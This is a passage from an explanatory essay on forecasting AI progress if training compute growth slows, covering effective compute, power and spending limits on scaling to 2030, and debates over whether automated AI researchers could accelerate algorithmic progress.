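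Other forecasters use effective compute, which multiplies the compute in a training run by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make it three times as useful each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If training compute stops growing, the forecast depends on how fast methods improve.

| Progress in methods once compute stops growing | Growth in effective compute | Speed compared with before |
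|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 3× a year | 44% |
| Half as fast | 1.7× a year | 22% |
| Stops as well | none | 0% |

The speeds compare growth on a logarithmic scale. Simple models use the first row because they treat the two factors as independent. The LSTM experiments suggest a speed closer to the second row, since the measured gains were about half as fast at a fixed amount of compute. The third row would apply if researchers could find better methods only by using more and more compute for experiments.

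*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) develops this last idea. In its model, time horizons depend on training compute and on methods, and methods improve as developers invest more compute in research. Both horizons and compute grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under the model, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

For example, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and time horizons double every four months. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, compute doubles half as often, so horizons double every eight months and grow 8-fold over two years instead of 64-fold. Using OpenAI's projections for its own compute, the paper finds that AI might complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

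This is a useful warning, but the evidence for strict proportionality is thin. Spending, data and the number of researchers also grew during those years, and could explain part of the steady relationship with compute. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development enough to make up for the missing compute.

### How long can compute keep growing?

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and about 200 times 10^27 FLOP, the upper end of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a developer starting from Astra would reach that scale in a little under four years, in the middle of 2030.

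Even if chips became four times as efficient and the run lasted twice as long, 200 times the compute would need 25 times the power. Starting from the 150 megawatts needed for 100,000 older GPUs, that is about 3.75 gigawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, so one run would need roughly four sites of that size. A developer could link several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but would have to exchange data between them quickly enough.

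Companies are still increasing their spending. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, according to Fortune. But if the four companies' spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2030. Long before then, they would need matching revenue or investors willing to wait for it. A lack of money could slow the growth of compute even if electricity and chips did not.

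### Could automated researchers make up for it?

If compute grows slowly, AI systems might sustain progress by inventing better methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens once an AI company's systems can do about as much research as its human staff. More efficient methods would let the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which could find further improvements. Progress would accelerate if each improvement came sooner than the last.

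Forecasters often express this with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, assuming for simplicity that research effort rises in step with efficiency and the first doubling takes six months. In the middle column, *r* is 1.4 but every step takes 50% longer.

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1.4, 50% slower | *r* = 0.7 |
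|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.0 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 5.0 | 14.6 |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Forethought argues that a shortage of data would resemble the case in the middle column. An AI will understand a method it invented last week less well than the transformer, because people have written millions of pages about the transformer and nothing about the new method. It will also run out of human experts to learn from once it is better than they are. Both problems slow research, but if they slow every step equally, progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the time needed.

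That argument depends on the delay staying the same at every step. The first new method may be similar enough to the transformer for the old textbooks to help, but the third may be unlike anything in them. If each delay were longer than the one before, progress might not speed up at all.

Patel doubts that the process would get started, because he finds it very implausible that AI systems doing research without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner, when people have failed to do so for most of a century. But researchers don't need to have every ability they are trying to build. Engineers who can't fly designed aeroplanes, and a system that learns slowly may still be good at running experiments. It is unclear how much progress such a system could make.

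A shortage of compute could be harder to overcome than a shortage of data. Forethought accepts that if some methods work well only at large scale, progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve *r* and move the company from the first column of the table to the last. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an accelerating process, though it treats the problem as separate from data.

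Some improvements are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. An automated researcher limited to small experiments could easily have underestimated it too.

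Sutskever is more hopeful about small experiments. He told Patel that his own company can prove its ideas without the largest computers, because rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total.

If automated researchers found a method that learns from as little data as a person does, they would still have to apply it outside the laboratory. Forethought calculates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job. Companies may refuse to share such recordings with a business that could sell the resulting skills to their competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts and competition would overcome most of this resistance, and that AI could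 learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Others think even an efficient learner would need long practice in real workplaces, and that companies can't speed up this practice just by adding chips.
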